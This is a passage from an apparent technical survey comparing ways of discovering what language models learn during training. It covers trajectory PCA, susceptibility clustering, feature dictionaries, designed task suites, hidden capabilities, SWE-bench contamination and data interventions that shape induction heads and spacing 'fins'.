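Wang, Baker and colleagues don't know why the seeds differed, so the evidence for the fin is stronger than the evidence for how it formed. However, all four runs used the same architecture, kind of data and tokenizer (the program that divides text into tokens). The tokenizer often represents spaces as individual tokens, which probably made the fin more prominent.

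Whether the model counts is less certain. The heads respond differently after a long run of spaces, but the model might have learned only that longer runs are more likely to continue. Wang, Baker and colleagues found no complete mechanism and didn't test the explanation by intervening on the model. One could change the number of spaces in otherwise identical passages and see whether the predictions depend on the exact number.

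### What the leading components miss

The fin is not visible in a plot of the first three principal components at the end of training, although these components explain 98.4% of the variance. In that plot, its tokens are inside a dense cluster. Another group, a streak of numbers that come mostly from mathematics problems, appears only in PC5. The middle column below gives each component's published share of the variance, and the last column gives its share of the variance that remains after removing PC1.

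| Component | Share of variance | Share without PC1 |
|---|---|---|
| PC1 | 95.19% | – |
| PC2 | 2.62% | 54% |
| PC3 | 0.58% | 12% |
| PC4 | 0.33% | 7% |
| PC5 | 0.28% | 6% |
| PC6 | 0.22% | 5% |

A researcher who kept enough components to explain 95% of the variance would keep only PC1. She would lose the fin, the numbers, and induction, which is the best-understood mechanism in the model. Even if she removed PC1, she would have no reason to choose PC5 over PC4 or PC6 based on their shares of the variance.

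UMAP's advantage here may come partly from using more of the data. It used all 16 columns, while the PCA plot showed three components. Wang, Baker and colleagues infer that the information separating the fin is in PC4 or later, so someone who inspected every component might have found the fin too. Inspecting 16 components would take an afternoon, and inspecting the 99 that the researcher's table of losses can produce would take longer.

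These components describe differences between tokens at one checkpoint, not changes over training. But trajectory PCA also ranks its components by variance, and its first component usually tracks general progress. A researcher looking for unexpected capabilities should therefore remove that component, examine what remains, and check whether any groups found there also appear in training runs with other seeds.

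### Hundreds of clusters in one checkpoint

In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) took this approach with Pythia-14M. They computed the susceptibilities of its attention heads on 780,000 tokens. They then subtracted each token's average across heads, which is equivalent to removing PC1, and linked every token to its nearest neighbours.

They searched this network for groups with low conductance, which is roughly the share of a group's links that lead outside it. If a group's members have 100 link-ends in total and 10 belong to links that leave the group, its conductance is 0.1. A random set of tokens has a conductance close to 1. Their program starts from a random token, looks for a well-separated group around it, removes that group, and repeats. It found 510 clusters without anyone picking them out by eye on a map.

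Some clusters separate different uses of the same token, such as an asterisk that means multiplication and one that marks italics. Other clusters group different tokens with the same role, such as "will", "must", "should" and "would" after a subject. Gordon and colleagues examined a random sample of 30 clusters and judged that, in most of them, a single theme described more than 90% of the examples.

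One cluster of prepositions has 7,071 tokens, while a cluster of dashes between phrases has only 60, or about one in 13,000 tokens. The leading principal components would probably have missed a pattern that rare.

About half of the clusters, 259 of 510, matched features from sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild another model's internal activity from a large dictionary of features, with only a few active at a time. Gordon and colleagues counted a match when a feature was unusually active on a cluster's tokens and mostly inactive on other clusters. The agreement between two different methods is encouraging, but the features came from Pythia-70M, a larger model, because none were available for the 14-million-parameter model. A token can also have several active features but belong to only one cluster, so Gordon and colleagues warn against overinterpreting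 the match rate.

"Modes" in *Towards Spectroscopy* means data modes, not modes of variation during training. Gordon and colleagues define them through the singular value decomposition of the true probabilities of each next token after each context. They show that a token's susceptibility vector, its list of values for all the heads, is a weighted sum of the model's responses to pairs of these patterns:

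$$\chi_{xy} = \sum_{\alpha,\beta} s_{\alpha\beta}(xy)\,\chi_{\alpha\beta} - \bar\chi.$$

Here α indexes patterns in contexts, β indexes patterns in next tokens, and *s* measures how strongly each pair of patterns accounts for this token in this context. The weights *s* depend only on the data, while χ_αβ depends on the model. If two tokens follow their contexts for similar reasons, their weights are similar, so their susceptibilities are too. Tokens can also end up in the same cluster because the model hasn't learned the difference between them. Nobody can compute the true probabilities for natural text, so the link between a particular cluster and a data mode remains a hypothesis.

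The clusters describe only the trained model, so they don't show when it learned each pattern or whether it learned any of them suddenly. Gordon and colleagues expect the response to a data mode to be near zero early in training and to grow as the model develops structure for it. Measuring the same tokens at earlier checkpoints could test this.

Gordon and colleagues measured the same tokens in larger Pythia models, up to 1.4 billion parameters, and found that the clusters remained better connected than random sets. But when they searched those models for new clusters, they found only 241 to 358. They suggest that sampling becomes harder and distances become noisier in larger models, and that more patterns may blur the clusters together.

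Cost is another obstacle. Baker and colleagues report that measuring every attention head at one checkpoint cost about $2,000 for Pythia-410M and $5,000 for Pythia-1.4B, so measuring 100 checkpoints of the larger model would cost about $500,000. They normally use fewer checkpoints, spaced roughly logarithmically, and expect to reduce the cost by measuring only some of the heads.

### Following features through training

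Researchers can also track what changes inside a model with a dictionary of features. In *The Birth of Knowledge*, Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025) used one to study 25 checkpoints of Pythia-12B, which is about 4,000 times the size of the model with the spacing fin. They ran 26,074 exam questions through the model and recorded its internal activity at the last token of each. They trained the dictionary, a sparse autoencoder, on the final checkpoint, then applied it to the earlier ones to see which features were active.

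Fewer than 3% of the tracked features were active during the first 1,000 steps, and more than 99% were active at the end. The share grew unevenly, falling by 32 percentage points between steps 20,000 and 30,000, then rising by 56 points over the next 10,000. Features related to physics, mathematics, economics, law and philosophy appeared early, while those related to history, biology, chemistry and business stayed inactive until about step 10,000.

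These times are hard to interpret because the dictionary came from the final checkpoint. An earlier checkpoint might represent the same concept in a different direction, and then the feature would seem missing. The sudden fall could reflect such a change in direction rather than a loss of knowledge. Sawmya and colleagues suggest that the model may have reorganised its representations, or that training became less effective for a while. The dictionary also can't reveal a feature that the model developed and later lost, much as the small regression transformers lost their ability to handle new tasks.

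The early activity needs similar caution because the dictionary keeps the single strongest feature for each question, however weak the match, so some features are active even before the model has learned anything. The results for individual subjects also depend on imprecise labels. A language model named each feature, and another program matched the names to subjects. The only three features matched to history were "Social Dynamics and Influence", "Comparative Analysis" and "Ethical and Cultural Positions", none of which is specifically about history.

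Sawmya and colleagues used the same dictionary to compare finished models of different sizes, after rotating each model's activity to align it with that of the 12-billion-parameter model. The share of active features jumped by 93 percentage points between 160 million and 410 million parameters. The similarity of local structure after rotation also improved sharply from 410 million parameters onward, so part of the jump may reflect better alignment instead of new concepts.

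They describe their work as primarily descriptive, and they did not ablate any features to see whether the model's answers got worse. Their results therefore show when certain patterns of activity appear, but not whether the model needs them for the exams.

*Learning to Read Out* (2026) studies the part of the model that turns internal activity into logits. It fits a single dictionary, called a crosscoder, to all the checkpoints at once. Training a separate dictionary at every checkpoint would also avoid dependence on the final checkpoint, but the features would be difficult to match. Feature 12 in one dictionary need not correspond to feature 12 in the next, and dictionaries trained from different random seeds learn partly different features.

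In this crosscoder, each token has one code per feature, shared by all checkpoints, but each feature has a separate direction at every checkpoint. The length of that direction measures how strongly the feature affects the logits of its tokens. If a feature had lengths of 0, 0, 0.8 and 1.1 at four successive checkpoints, it would have appeared between the second and third. A feature can change direction during training without seeming to disappear.

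*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) also uses crosscoders to compare checkpoints from language model training, up to three at a time. Each dictionary has 16,384 features and trains on about 400 million tokens with one A100 processor, and the researchers repeated the training with three random seeds. Comparing few checkpoints keeps the problem manageable but limits how precisely one can date a feature. A crosscoder can also include a feature that the model later loses, if one of its checkpoints comes from the period when the feature exists.

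## What do discovered modes show that benchmark suites do not, and the reverse?

Wang, Baker and colleagues found the spacing fin even though no one had designed a test for it, but they still don't know whether the model can count spaces. Benchmark scores are easier to interpret because the suite's designers know what each task requires, but the scores don't cover abilities the designers left out.

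### Both depend on inputs that someone chose

Discovery also depends on which probe items people select, because it can't detect an ability that none of them requires. If an ability affects one token in 10,000, a random probe set of 1,000 tokens has a 90% chance of missing it. The researcher would need about 30,000 tokens for a 95% chance of including even one that the ability affects, and more than that to discover the ability, because a single token can't form a group.

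Choosing a probe set is still less demanding than designing a benchmark. Someone has to think of an ability before writing a benchmark task for it, but a probe set only needs to include text in which the ability happens to be useful.

Per-token measurements are also a poor guide to abilities that require a long series of actions. A coding benchmark can give a model a software repository and check whether its finished changes work. On a fixed text, the model predicts each token from context that a person wrote, so it never has to recover from its own mistakes. Two models could have similar losses on a programmer's solution even if only one could have written it.

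### A designed suite used during training

*What do Language Models Learn and When? The Implicit Curriculum Hypothesis* (April 2026) makes the strongest case for designed tasks, using a suite of them to follow models through training. Ordinary benchmarks often test several skills at once. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, requires reading, planning and arithmetic, so a stalled score doesn't show which skill is missing. The study instead used 91 small tasks. Fifty-three were simple, such as copying a string, making a noun plural or naming a country's capital. The other 38 combined simple operations, such as putting a verb in its "-ing" form and writing it in capitals, so "run" became "RUNNING".

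The researchers tested about 20 checkpoints from each of ten models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. They counted a task as learned at the first checkpoint where accuracy passed 80%, then compared the order in which each pair of models learned the tasks. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. The models learned copying first, then simple string operations and finding facts in a passage, then logic and world knowledge, and finally multi-step arithmetic and harder reasoning.

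The agreement depends heavily on the definition of learning. When the researchers counted a task as learned once a model reached half of its own best score, the average correlation fell to 0.53, and the lowest was 0.09. They suggest that a weak model can pass this mark without being able to do the task. For example, a model whose accuracy peaks at 4% needs only 2%. The fixed threshold also has a weakness, because all the tasks a model never learns tie for last place, so two models' shared failures count as agreement about the order.

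In 54 of 76 cases, the combined task emerged no earlier than either of its components. This count includes ties, which must be common with 91 tasks and so few checkpoints. In 19 cases the combined task emerged before one component, and in three it emerged before both.

The study also estimated learning curves from the models' internal activity. For each task, the researchers averaged the activity at the last token of prompts that the model answered correctly to get what they call a function vector. They then estimated the accuracy curve of a held-out combined task from the curves of other tasks, giving more weight to tasks with similar vectors. The squared correlation between estimated and real curves averaged 0.68 to 0.84, depending on the model.

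A squared correlation measures whether two curves have the same shape, regardless of their height. When the researchers used only simple tasks to make the estimates for the 13-billion-parameter model, the squared correlation rose from 0.84 to 0.86, but the average error in accuracy also rose, from 10 to 24 percentage points.

These estimates also aren't forecasts, because each one uses the other tasks' accuracies at the same point in training. A function vector exists only if someone has written the task and the model can sometimes do it. The researchers left out tasks whose accuracy hardly changed. The method might therefore save a developer from running every task at every checkpoint, but it wouldn't reveal an ability that nobody had thought to test.

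### Names and comparisons

Unlike a designed task, a discovered axis is named only after it is found. In *Characterizing Model-Native Skills*, Kang, Dabas and colleagues (2026) applied PCA to the internal activity of two finished models as they processed mathematics solutions. They then showed GPT-5 the most extreme examples on each axis and asked it to describe the contrast. In both models, the first component had symbolic calculus at one end. At the other end were conceptual arguments about discrete structures such as graphs in Llama3-8B, and proofs about strategies in combinatorial games in Qwen2.5-3B.

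The same data therefore gave different axes in different models, which makes it hard to rank the models along them. Still, choosing training data along one of these axes improved scores on mathematics tests more than choosing it by human-defined skills did, although Kang and colleagues first used small trial runs to pick a promising direction. An engineer can use an axis that has no clear name, but a safety evaluator needs to know what ability it represents.

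Fixed tasks make models much easier to compare. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines scores from 41 benchmarks into a single scale, so it can compare models released years apart, even when one benchmark is too easy for the newer model and another is too hard for the older one. Joint trajectory PCA can also compare several models, but not easily if they use different tokenizers.

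### PCA on benchmark scores

Researchers also apply PCA to benchmark scores, which can make a suite look like a source of discovered modes. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan et al., 2024) used a table with a row for each of 77 finished models and a column for each benchmark, covering general knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming, truthfulness and languages. PC1 explained nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three components together about 97%.

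PC1 was a weighted average of all the scores, which Ruan and colleagues call general capability. PC2 emphasised mathematics and programming, and PC3 mainly programming. Within a family of similarly trained models, the components changed roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

$$S_m \approx \theta_f \log C_m + \nu_f.$$

Here *S*ₘ contains the component scores of model *m*, and *C*ₘ is the compute used to train it. The constants θ and ν describe how efficiently family *f* converts compute into capability. Because the components are comparable across families, the researchers could use many models together to predict performance on a new task. They fitted S-shaped curves to 47 smaller-scale models and predicted the scores of 30 larger-scale ones, including on four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent. These predictions were more accurate than ones based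 on compute or model size. The researchers also preregistered predictions and later checked them on 20 newer models.

PC1 resembles the general progress component in trajectory PCA, but it describes variation between finished models, which can be quite different from variation during training. Suppose two models start with scores of zero in mathematics and programming. One improves steadily to 60% in mathematics and 40% in programming, and the other to 40% and 60%. Within each run, the two scores rise together, so PC1 of either trajectory has positive loadings on both. But the finished model that scores higher in mathematics scores lower in programming, so PC1 across the finished models has loadings with opposite signs on the two subjects.

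An ability that every finished model has would contribute almost nothing to a PCA of the models' scores, no matter how suddenly each model acquired it. Induction is probably an example, because Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads formed in every multi-layer model they studied.

Later work has questioned what PC1 represents even between models. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) argues that it is largely a proxy for model size. The thesis proposes a statistical model in which size affects capabilities, capabilities affect scores, and scores contain measurement error. On data from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, this statistical model removed the dominant factor and predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks better than the earlier approach. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model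 Capabilities* (2026) also found that PC1 rises clearly with compute on this leaderboard, while the upper limits of PC2 and PC3 hardly change. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) used the same leaderboard but concluded that different skills scale differently.

The number of components is also uncertain. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts one study that found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) with another that found a single general factor. Ruan and colleagues caution that the result depends heavily on which models and benchmarks go into the table. Their table had only a few columns, so it couldn't have shown many separate abilities.

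Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used a larger and more recent set of benchmarks and found that PC1 explained about half of the variance. PC2 explained only slightly more variance than one would expect from random data of the same shape. Several of Anthropic's Claude models were at one end of PC2 and OpenAI's models were at the other. Models with high PC2 scores tended to be strong in tasks such as operating a computer and weak in vision and advanced mathematics.

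Epoch AI discusses two explanations for the large first component. Models may have one underlying ability that helps with everything, or developers may work on many separate abilities at once. The Claude pattern is slight evidence for the second. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI notes that benchmarks covering a wide range of years tend to correlate more strongly, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. General progress can therefore make unrelated skills look like one skill when comparing finished models, much as it can within a training run.

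### Abilities that ordinary prompts don't reveal

Benchmarks and per-token losses measure how a model responds to particular inputs, so both can miss an ability that those inputs don't bring out. *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (Park, Okawa and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this with small diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. In the main experiment, the models trained on images of large red, large blue and small red circles, then had to generate small blue ones, which were not in the training data.

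The researchers plotted the checkpoints in what they call concept space, which here had two axes, accuracy for colour and accuracy for size. A separate classifier judged the images. At first, the models moved towards one of the familiar combinations, getting one attribute right and the other wrong. The path then turned sharply towards small blue circles. The researchers had chosen the axes in advance, so PCA couldn't have created this turn. Neither the loss nor the ordinary accuracy curve showed when the turn happened.

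With ordinary prompts, some of the five runs produced small blue circles reliably after about 8,000 steps, while others failed to do so. But two other methods worked in all five runs from about 6,000 steps, around the time of the turn:

- The researchers strengthened the internal signal for a concept such as blue while the model generated the image.
- They asked for a more extreme colour, for instance by changing the requested red, green and blue values from (0.4, 0.4, 0.6) to (0.3, 0.3, 0.7).

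They also took the prompt-processing module from a finished model that responded to ordinary prompts and put it into earlier checkpoints. With this module, checkpoints could draw small blue circles from about the same point in training as with the other methods. Apparently the model already had the ability by then and spent the remaining steps learning to use it in response to ordinary prompts.

In a more realistic experiment, Park and colleagues trained a model on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Ordinary prompts didn't reliably produce women wearing hats at any point in two million training steps, but changing the model's internal activity reliably produced them from about step 500,000. They suggest that hidden abilities may be common in generative models, although most of their evidence comes from simple synthetic images. They also chose the concepts beforehand, as a benchmark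 designer would, so concept space is a way to track known abilities rather than discover unknown ones.

*The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (Billa, 2026) has since tested a related idea on eight tasks, including sorting and multiplication, using models with between 405,000 and 151 million parameters. A linear classifier could read the right answer from a model's internal activity at checkpoints where the model couldn't yet produce it. This is weaker evidence of a hidden ability than the image experiments provide, because the classifier was trained on labelled answers and may have computed part of the solution itself.

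Billa also measured how many dimensions the models' internal activity effectively used. This number fell sharply and then recovered before the models learned the hard tasks. In Pythia-2.8B, the change came about 49,000 steps before the model learned to answer 26 logical deduction questions. But in the smaller models, the fall came within the first 1,000 steps on every task, so it was bound to precede anything they learned later. The measurement also uses examples of a particular task, so someone has to choose the task first.

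A low benchmark score or the absence of a mode is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. Park and colleagues mention the example of language models, which did much better on many BIG-Bench tasks when prompted to reason step by step.

### How a fixed suite decays

A clear, widely used test can become misleading once models have been trained on its problems. SWE-bench and its successors give a model a software repository and a description of a problem, then run hidden tests on its solution. To create SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported in February 2026 that every leading model OpenAI tested had been trained on some of the problems or solutions. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro.

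In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The pass rate of leading models on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An audit using AI agents under human supervision classed 200 tasks as broken, and software engineers who reviewed the flagged tasks put the number at 249. Some tests rejected correct solutions, others accepted incomplete ones, and some problem descriptions left out requirements or pointed to the wrong behaviour.

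If those counts are right, the working tasks make up 66% to 73% of the total, so a pass rate of 80.3% must include at least 8 to 14 percentage points from broken tasks. Some of those passes may be incomplete solutions that weak tests accepted. Others may come from the model correctly guessing unstated requirements or having seen the published solution.

Discovered modes avoid some of these problems. Probe text needs no hidden tests because the next token serves as the answer, although the loss penalises a model for preferring a good alternative. A researcher can also switch to newly written text if she suspects the old text has leaked into the training data. Developers also have little reason to train for a mode that has no public score.

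Contamination can also create a mode. If the training data include copies of several probe passages, the losses on those passages may fall together as the model memorises them. Testing fresh passages of the same kind would help distinguish memorisation from a new skill. A training trajectory might also reveal contamination in a benchmark. If the loss on a published solution drops suddenly while the loss on similar unpublished solutions doesn't, the model has probably memorised the published one.

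### Cost, access and scale

Anyone who can send prompts to a model can run a benchmark on it, so Ruan and colleagues could include GPT-4 and Claude 2 in one analysis without having the weights. Trajectory methods need measurements from many checkpoints, so independent researchers depend on developers to publish those checkpoints. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* used Pythia, OLMo and LLM360 models for this reason.

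Benchmarks take a lot of expert time to prepare, and checking them later adds more. The original review of SWE-bench Verified involved about 5,100 individual assessments, and the human part of the SWE-bench Pro audit involved about 1,400. Recording losses takes little preparation, but someone then has to interpret the modes, many of which may be uninteresting. Methods that need gradients or susceptibilities require far more computation.

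The table gives the largest model that each study followed through training.

| Method | Largest model, in parameters | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Designed tasks | 13 billion | *What do Language Models Learn and When?* |
| Trajectory PCA | 13 billion | Olsson and colleagues |
| Feature dictionary | 12 billion | Sawmya and colleagues |
| Dimensions of internal activity | 2.8 billion | Billa |
| Sigmoid fits to token losses | 1.5 billion | Wang, Yang and colleagues |
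| POLCA | 40 million | Kangaslahti and colleagues |
| Local learning coefficient | 3 million | Hoogland and colleagues |
| Susceptibilities | 3 million | Baker and colleagues |
| Joint trajectory PCA of outputs | 2.65 million | Carroll and colleagues |

The figure for trajectory PCA overstates the method's success at discovery, because Olsson and colleagues already knew about the event they were examining. The more surprising patterns, such as the spacing fin, came from a model with about 3 million parameters, while Kearns says the largest language models may now have trillions.

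Proposals for using these methods in practice are still tentative. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* suggests that developers could use its tasks to see whether a model is learning abilities ahead of schedule. Billa suggests studying small models first to learn what to expect from a larger training run. Neither reports that a developer has used its method to decide what to evaluate. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI says that it tracks progress with external and internal benchmarks and uses the results in safety and deployment decisions. To remedy flawed benchmarks, it proposes that experienced software developers write better ones.

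### Turning a mode into a test

The two approaches can be combined by using a mode to suggest a new benchmark task. Suppose the researcher finds a group of tokens whose losses drop together around step 15,000, and most of them are spaces at the start of a line of computer code. She could proceed as follows:

1. Run the existing benchmark suite on the checkpoints around step 15,000. If the score on one task rises at the same time, she may have found an ability that the suite already covers.
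2. Describe the suspected ability precisely enough that a test could prove her wrong. For example, the model might have learned to work out how far to indent a line from the structure of the program.
3. Write new programs in which the next line needs an indentation of 4, 8 or 12 spaces that differs from the line before. Add a control set in which copying the previous line's indentation gives the right answer.
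4. Test the checkpoints before and after the drop. If the model improves only on the control set, it has probably learned to copy the indentation.
5. Try other prompts, such as ones with worked examples, on the earlier checkpoints. The model may have had the ability before ordinary prompts revealed it.
6. Add the successful test to the suite and run it on other models, keeping some of the programs private.

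The new test scores the finished line of code, so it also works for models with different tokenizers. If the model has learned only to copy, the researcher has avoided giving the mode a misleading name.

Existing benchmarks can help with discovery too. If the researcher adds a few hundred benchmark questions and answers to her probe set, she will know what some of the columns represent. A mode with large loadings on ordinary text but near-zero loadings on those questions would be a good place to look for an ability that the suite doesn't test.

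## How could one tell that a mode is a meaningful behaviour?

In the researcher's table, the losses on forty name endings fell together around step 6,000. Five tests can help her decide whether the model has learned to repeat names, the tokens have something simpler in common, or she is reading a theme into them.

| Test | What passing looks like | What failing looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Write a description from some high-loading examples and use it to predict others | The description picks out examples she had set aside | The description fits only the examples she read |
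| Repeat the analysis with new seeds, probe sets and checkpoint spacings | Similar tokens group together each time | The group appears in only one run or with only one spacing |
| Forecast performance on a new task | Models improve on the task when she predicted they would | They improve at another time, or the overall loss predicts the time equally well |
| Change the relevant component or training data | The suspected behaviour changes and little else does | The behaviour stays the same, or almost everything changes |
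| Compare the mode with simple explanations | The group still stands out after she accounts for them | Word frequency or a similar statistic accounts for the group |

No single test is enough. Finding the same mode in several models doesn't rule out a pattern that comes from the text, since such a pattern will probably return in every model trained on that text. Deleting an important part of the model will make the suspected behaviour worse, along with nearly everything else.

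### Labels that fit by chance

Anyone who reads ten examples in search of a theme will probably find one. Suppose a researcher would notice any of 100 unrelated properties, such as being a noun or following a comma, and 40% of all tokens have each property. In a random group of ten tokens, the chance that at least eight share a particular property is 1.2%, but the chance that at least eight share at least one of the 100 properties is 71%.

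Kangaslahti and colleagues reduced this risk by having a program label their Wikipedia clusters first. They then refined the labels by hand and checked that each one fitted the ten most typical examples in its cluster. But examples that helped to produce a label can't confirm it, and the most typical examples are likely to be more alike than the rest of the cluster.

A stricter procedure would keep the person who judges a label from knowing which examples it came from:

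1. Split the cluster at random and write the description from one half.
2. Mix tokens from the other half with control tokens of similar frequency and difficulty. If the description is "repeated names", include names that appear for the first time.
3. Ask someone who hasn't seen the clusters to decide which tokens fit the description.
4. Do the same for random groups of tokens, with descriptions written in the same way.

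If a coin flip decides whether each of 20 tokens comes from the cluster or the controls, a rater who guesses will get at least 15 right about 2% of the time. A researcher who tests 50 meaningless clusters should expect about one to pass at that threshold. The random groups are a check on the procedure, because if raters do much better than chance on them, something other than the description must be giving them clues.

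### Two abilities that improve together

A good description still doesn't show that a mode is one ability. Suppose learning ability A lowers the loss on token *i* by *A*ᵢ, and learning ability B lowers it by *B*ᵢ. If *a*(*t*) and *b*(*t*) are the shares of each ability that the model has learned by checkpoint *t*, the loss is

$$\ell_i(t) = c_i - A_i\,a(t) - B_i\,b(t),$$

where *c*ᵢ is the starting loss. If the two abilities always improve together in a run, *a*(*t*) = *b*(*t*), and this becomes

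$$\ell_i(t) = c_i - (A_i + B_i)\,a(t).$$

The losses now depend only on the sum of *A*ᵢ and *B*ᵢ, so no analysis of the losses from that run, including rotating the components or clustering, can separate the abilities. Measurements inside the model might separate them if the abilities use different weights.

A second run can solve the problem. In the table below, the model learns abilities A and B at step 6,000 in run 1, but in run 2 it learns A at step 4,000 and B at step 9,000.

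| Token | Depends on | Run 1, drop at step 6,000 | Run 2, drop at step 4,000 | Run 2, drop at step 9,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | B | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | A and B | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The three tokens are indistinguishable in run 1 but different in run 2. The researcher could get run 2 by trying other random seeds until the timing differs, or by changing the training data. If she removed the text that teaches B, for instance, the loss on token 1 would still drop by 2, but the loss on token 3 would drop by only 1.

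Two abilities might stay together in every run because they share a mechanism or because they depend on the same prerequisite. In the second case, new seeds may never separate them, but a change in the data that makes only one useful might. If they stay together after many such changes, it is reasonable to treat them as one ability.

### What different seeds reveal

Language models vary enough between seeds to make this approach practical. Baherwani and colleagues studied Pythia runs with ten seeds at each of five sizes, and found that the same ability emerged abruptly but at very different times across seeds. They dated an ability by the first checkpoint at which the model's most likely prediction was the right token, so two abilities learned between the same two checkpoints would still look simultaneous.

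They tested three tasks besides repeating a sequence of digits. In the first, the model had to complete a split word that had appeared earlier, predicting "tion" after "atten". In the second, it had to continue a numbered list. In the third, indirect object identification, it had to predict the name of the person receiving something (Mary) instead of the other name in the sentence (John).

Even small models learned to complete the repeated word fairly early, but most seeds often still lacked indirect object identification at about 124 million parameters. A model that reliably does one but not the other shows that the two behaviours are separable, even if a PCA of a single run suggests otherwise.

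These differences in timing make it risky to average runs before looking for modes. Suppose one run learns ability A at step 10,000 and ability B at step 40,000, and a second run learns B at step 10,000 and A at step 40,000. If each ability lowers the loss on its own tokens by 2, the averaged loss on each set of tokens falls by 1 at step 10,000 and by 1 again at step 40,000. In the average, the two abilities look like a single ability learned in two stages, which neither run contained. Joint trajectory PCA separates the two abilities because it stacks the runs instead of averaging them.

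Averaging runs also hides abrupt learning. If ten runs each improve sharply once, at widely spaced times, their average rises in ten small steps, which could easily look like gradual learning. The researcher could line up the runs at the moment each one learns A before averaging them. B would remain sharp in this average only if it followed A by about the same delay in every run, which would be a reason to suspect that the two are connected.

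However, ten seeds are too few to measure a weak connection between two abilities. The correlation between their learning times must be at least about 0.63 to be significant at the 5% level. A low correlation could also result from one ability varying little between runs.

The opposite mistake is to split one ability into several because its examples improve at different times. Baherwani and colleagues found that a single model learned different examples of the same copying task at different times. For seven of the 410-million-parameter models, they compared the 16 most influential attention heads for different examples. On average, six heads were the same, against about 1.5 expected by chance, so the examples probably relied partly on the same mechanism. They suggest that a model may learn how to copy all at once but learn when to copy at different rates for different examples. In one of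 the seven models, though, only two heads were the same, hardly more than expected by chance.

If they are right, tokens that depend on one mechanism can end up in several clusters. Clustering by timing can therefore split a single ability as well as merge separate ones. Running more seeds is most useful for detecting merged abilities.

Baherwani and colleagues also trained 160-million-parameter models on synthetic data before ordinary text, using either strings of nested brackets or grids of cells that change according to simple rules. Across four seeds, models with either kind of early training learned to complete the repeated word sooner than models trained only on text, even after counting the extra tokens. They did not consistently learn to continue numbered lists sooner. In one seed, only the model that started with the grids learned indirect object identification within 5,000 steps.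 The results suggest that early data can affect these abilities differently, but Baherwani and colleagues caution that four seeds are too few for firm conclusions.

### Changing the data to change a structure

A more direct approach is to use a discovered mode to choose the change in the data. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, did this with susceptibilities . If *dh* is a list of small changes to the data and *dμ* the resulting changes in the components' measurements, then

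$$d\mu = \chi\, dh, \qquad dh = \chi^{\dagger} d\mu.$$

The response matrix χ has one row per component and one column per data pattern. Its pseudoinverse χ† gives the smallest change in the data that should produce a desired change in the model. If the target is a single mode of χ, that change in the data is the mode's data pattern divided by its singular value. For a response of size 1, modes with singular values of 4 and 0.5 would need changes of size 0.25 and 2. The formula assumes infinitesimal changes, so it is less reliable for the weaker mode, which needs the larger change.

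Wang and Murfet tested this on the small two-layer language model in which PC2 of the susceptibilities had picked out the induction circuit. They scored the training tokens on PC2 and multiplied the weight of the most induction-like ones in the training loss by 0, 1, 2 or 4. They trained four models with each setting for about 20,000 steps.

With a weight of 0, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. With weights of 2 and 4, they formed earlier and had stronger attention patterns. Normal models usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while those with a weight of 4 often had three. In the first seed of each setting, PC2 explained 0.98% of the variance in susceptibilities with a weight of 0 and 2.96% with normal training.

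The intervention also had side effects. A weight of 0 somewhat changed the model's responses to word endings, other parts of words, numbers and opening brackets. The change for word endings isn't surprising, since PC2 contrasts them with repeated sequences. Among the runs that Wang and Murfet compared, normal training gave the lowest loss on ordinary text and a weight of 0 gave the highest.

This is good evidence that the tokens PC2 selects are needed for induction heads to form. It is weaker evidence that PC2 is the best way to find those tokens, because someone who already knew about induction could have masked repeated sequences directly. The experiment compared masking the selected tokens with normal training. A stricter control would mask an equal number of other tokens that are about as common and as hard to predict.

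Wang and Murfet also tried to remove the spacing fin, which earlier work had discovered without knowing what to look for, by replacing each run of consecutive spaces in the training text with a single space and training a new model. In the new model's map, the tokens that had formed the fin were spread along the tail in no clear order. The new model's loss was slightly higher on ordinary text but nearly identical to the original model's on text without long runs of spaces, which suggests that the damage was mostly confined to those runs.

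They then tried to create a similar structure by randomly replacing half of the closing curly brackets in the training text with runs of 1 to 50 closing curly brackets. The new model's map developed a fin of brackets, ordered by how many brackets preceded each one, while its loss on ordinary text was almost the same as the original model's. In both experiments the model's response to numbers also changed.

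These experiments link the fins to particular patterns in the data, which the maps alone could not do. But Wang and Murfet chose both changes by looking at the map, without using the formula. They also didn't test whether either model could count, so the original question about the spacing fin remains open.

### Two rules with the same answers

The clearest change in behaviour came from a different task, in which small transformers learned to classify strings of brackets as correctly or incorrectly formed. A model could check that every bracket closes in the right order, or only that there are equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The string "))((" passes the second check but not the first. The training data contained no strings like this, so both rules gave the right answer on every training example.

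This creates another identifiability problem. If the probe set comes from the same distribution as the training data, two models that follow different rules can have almost identical losses on it. To tell them apart, the researcher has to include strings on which the rules disagree, which requires suspecting that there are two rules.

Wang and Murfet used the excluded strings to identify which rule each of 30 trained models followed. They then measured how 1,024 ordinary training strings affected the complexity of each solution, estimated by its local learning coefficient (LLC). The strings that raised the nesting rule's complexity most, relative to the counting rule's, tended to be correctly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end. Adding more of these strings should therefore favour the counting rule. To favour the nesting rule, they added strings whose numbers of opening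 and closing brackets differed by two and whose order met a further condition.

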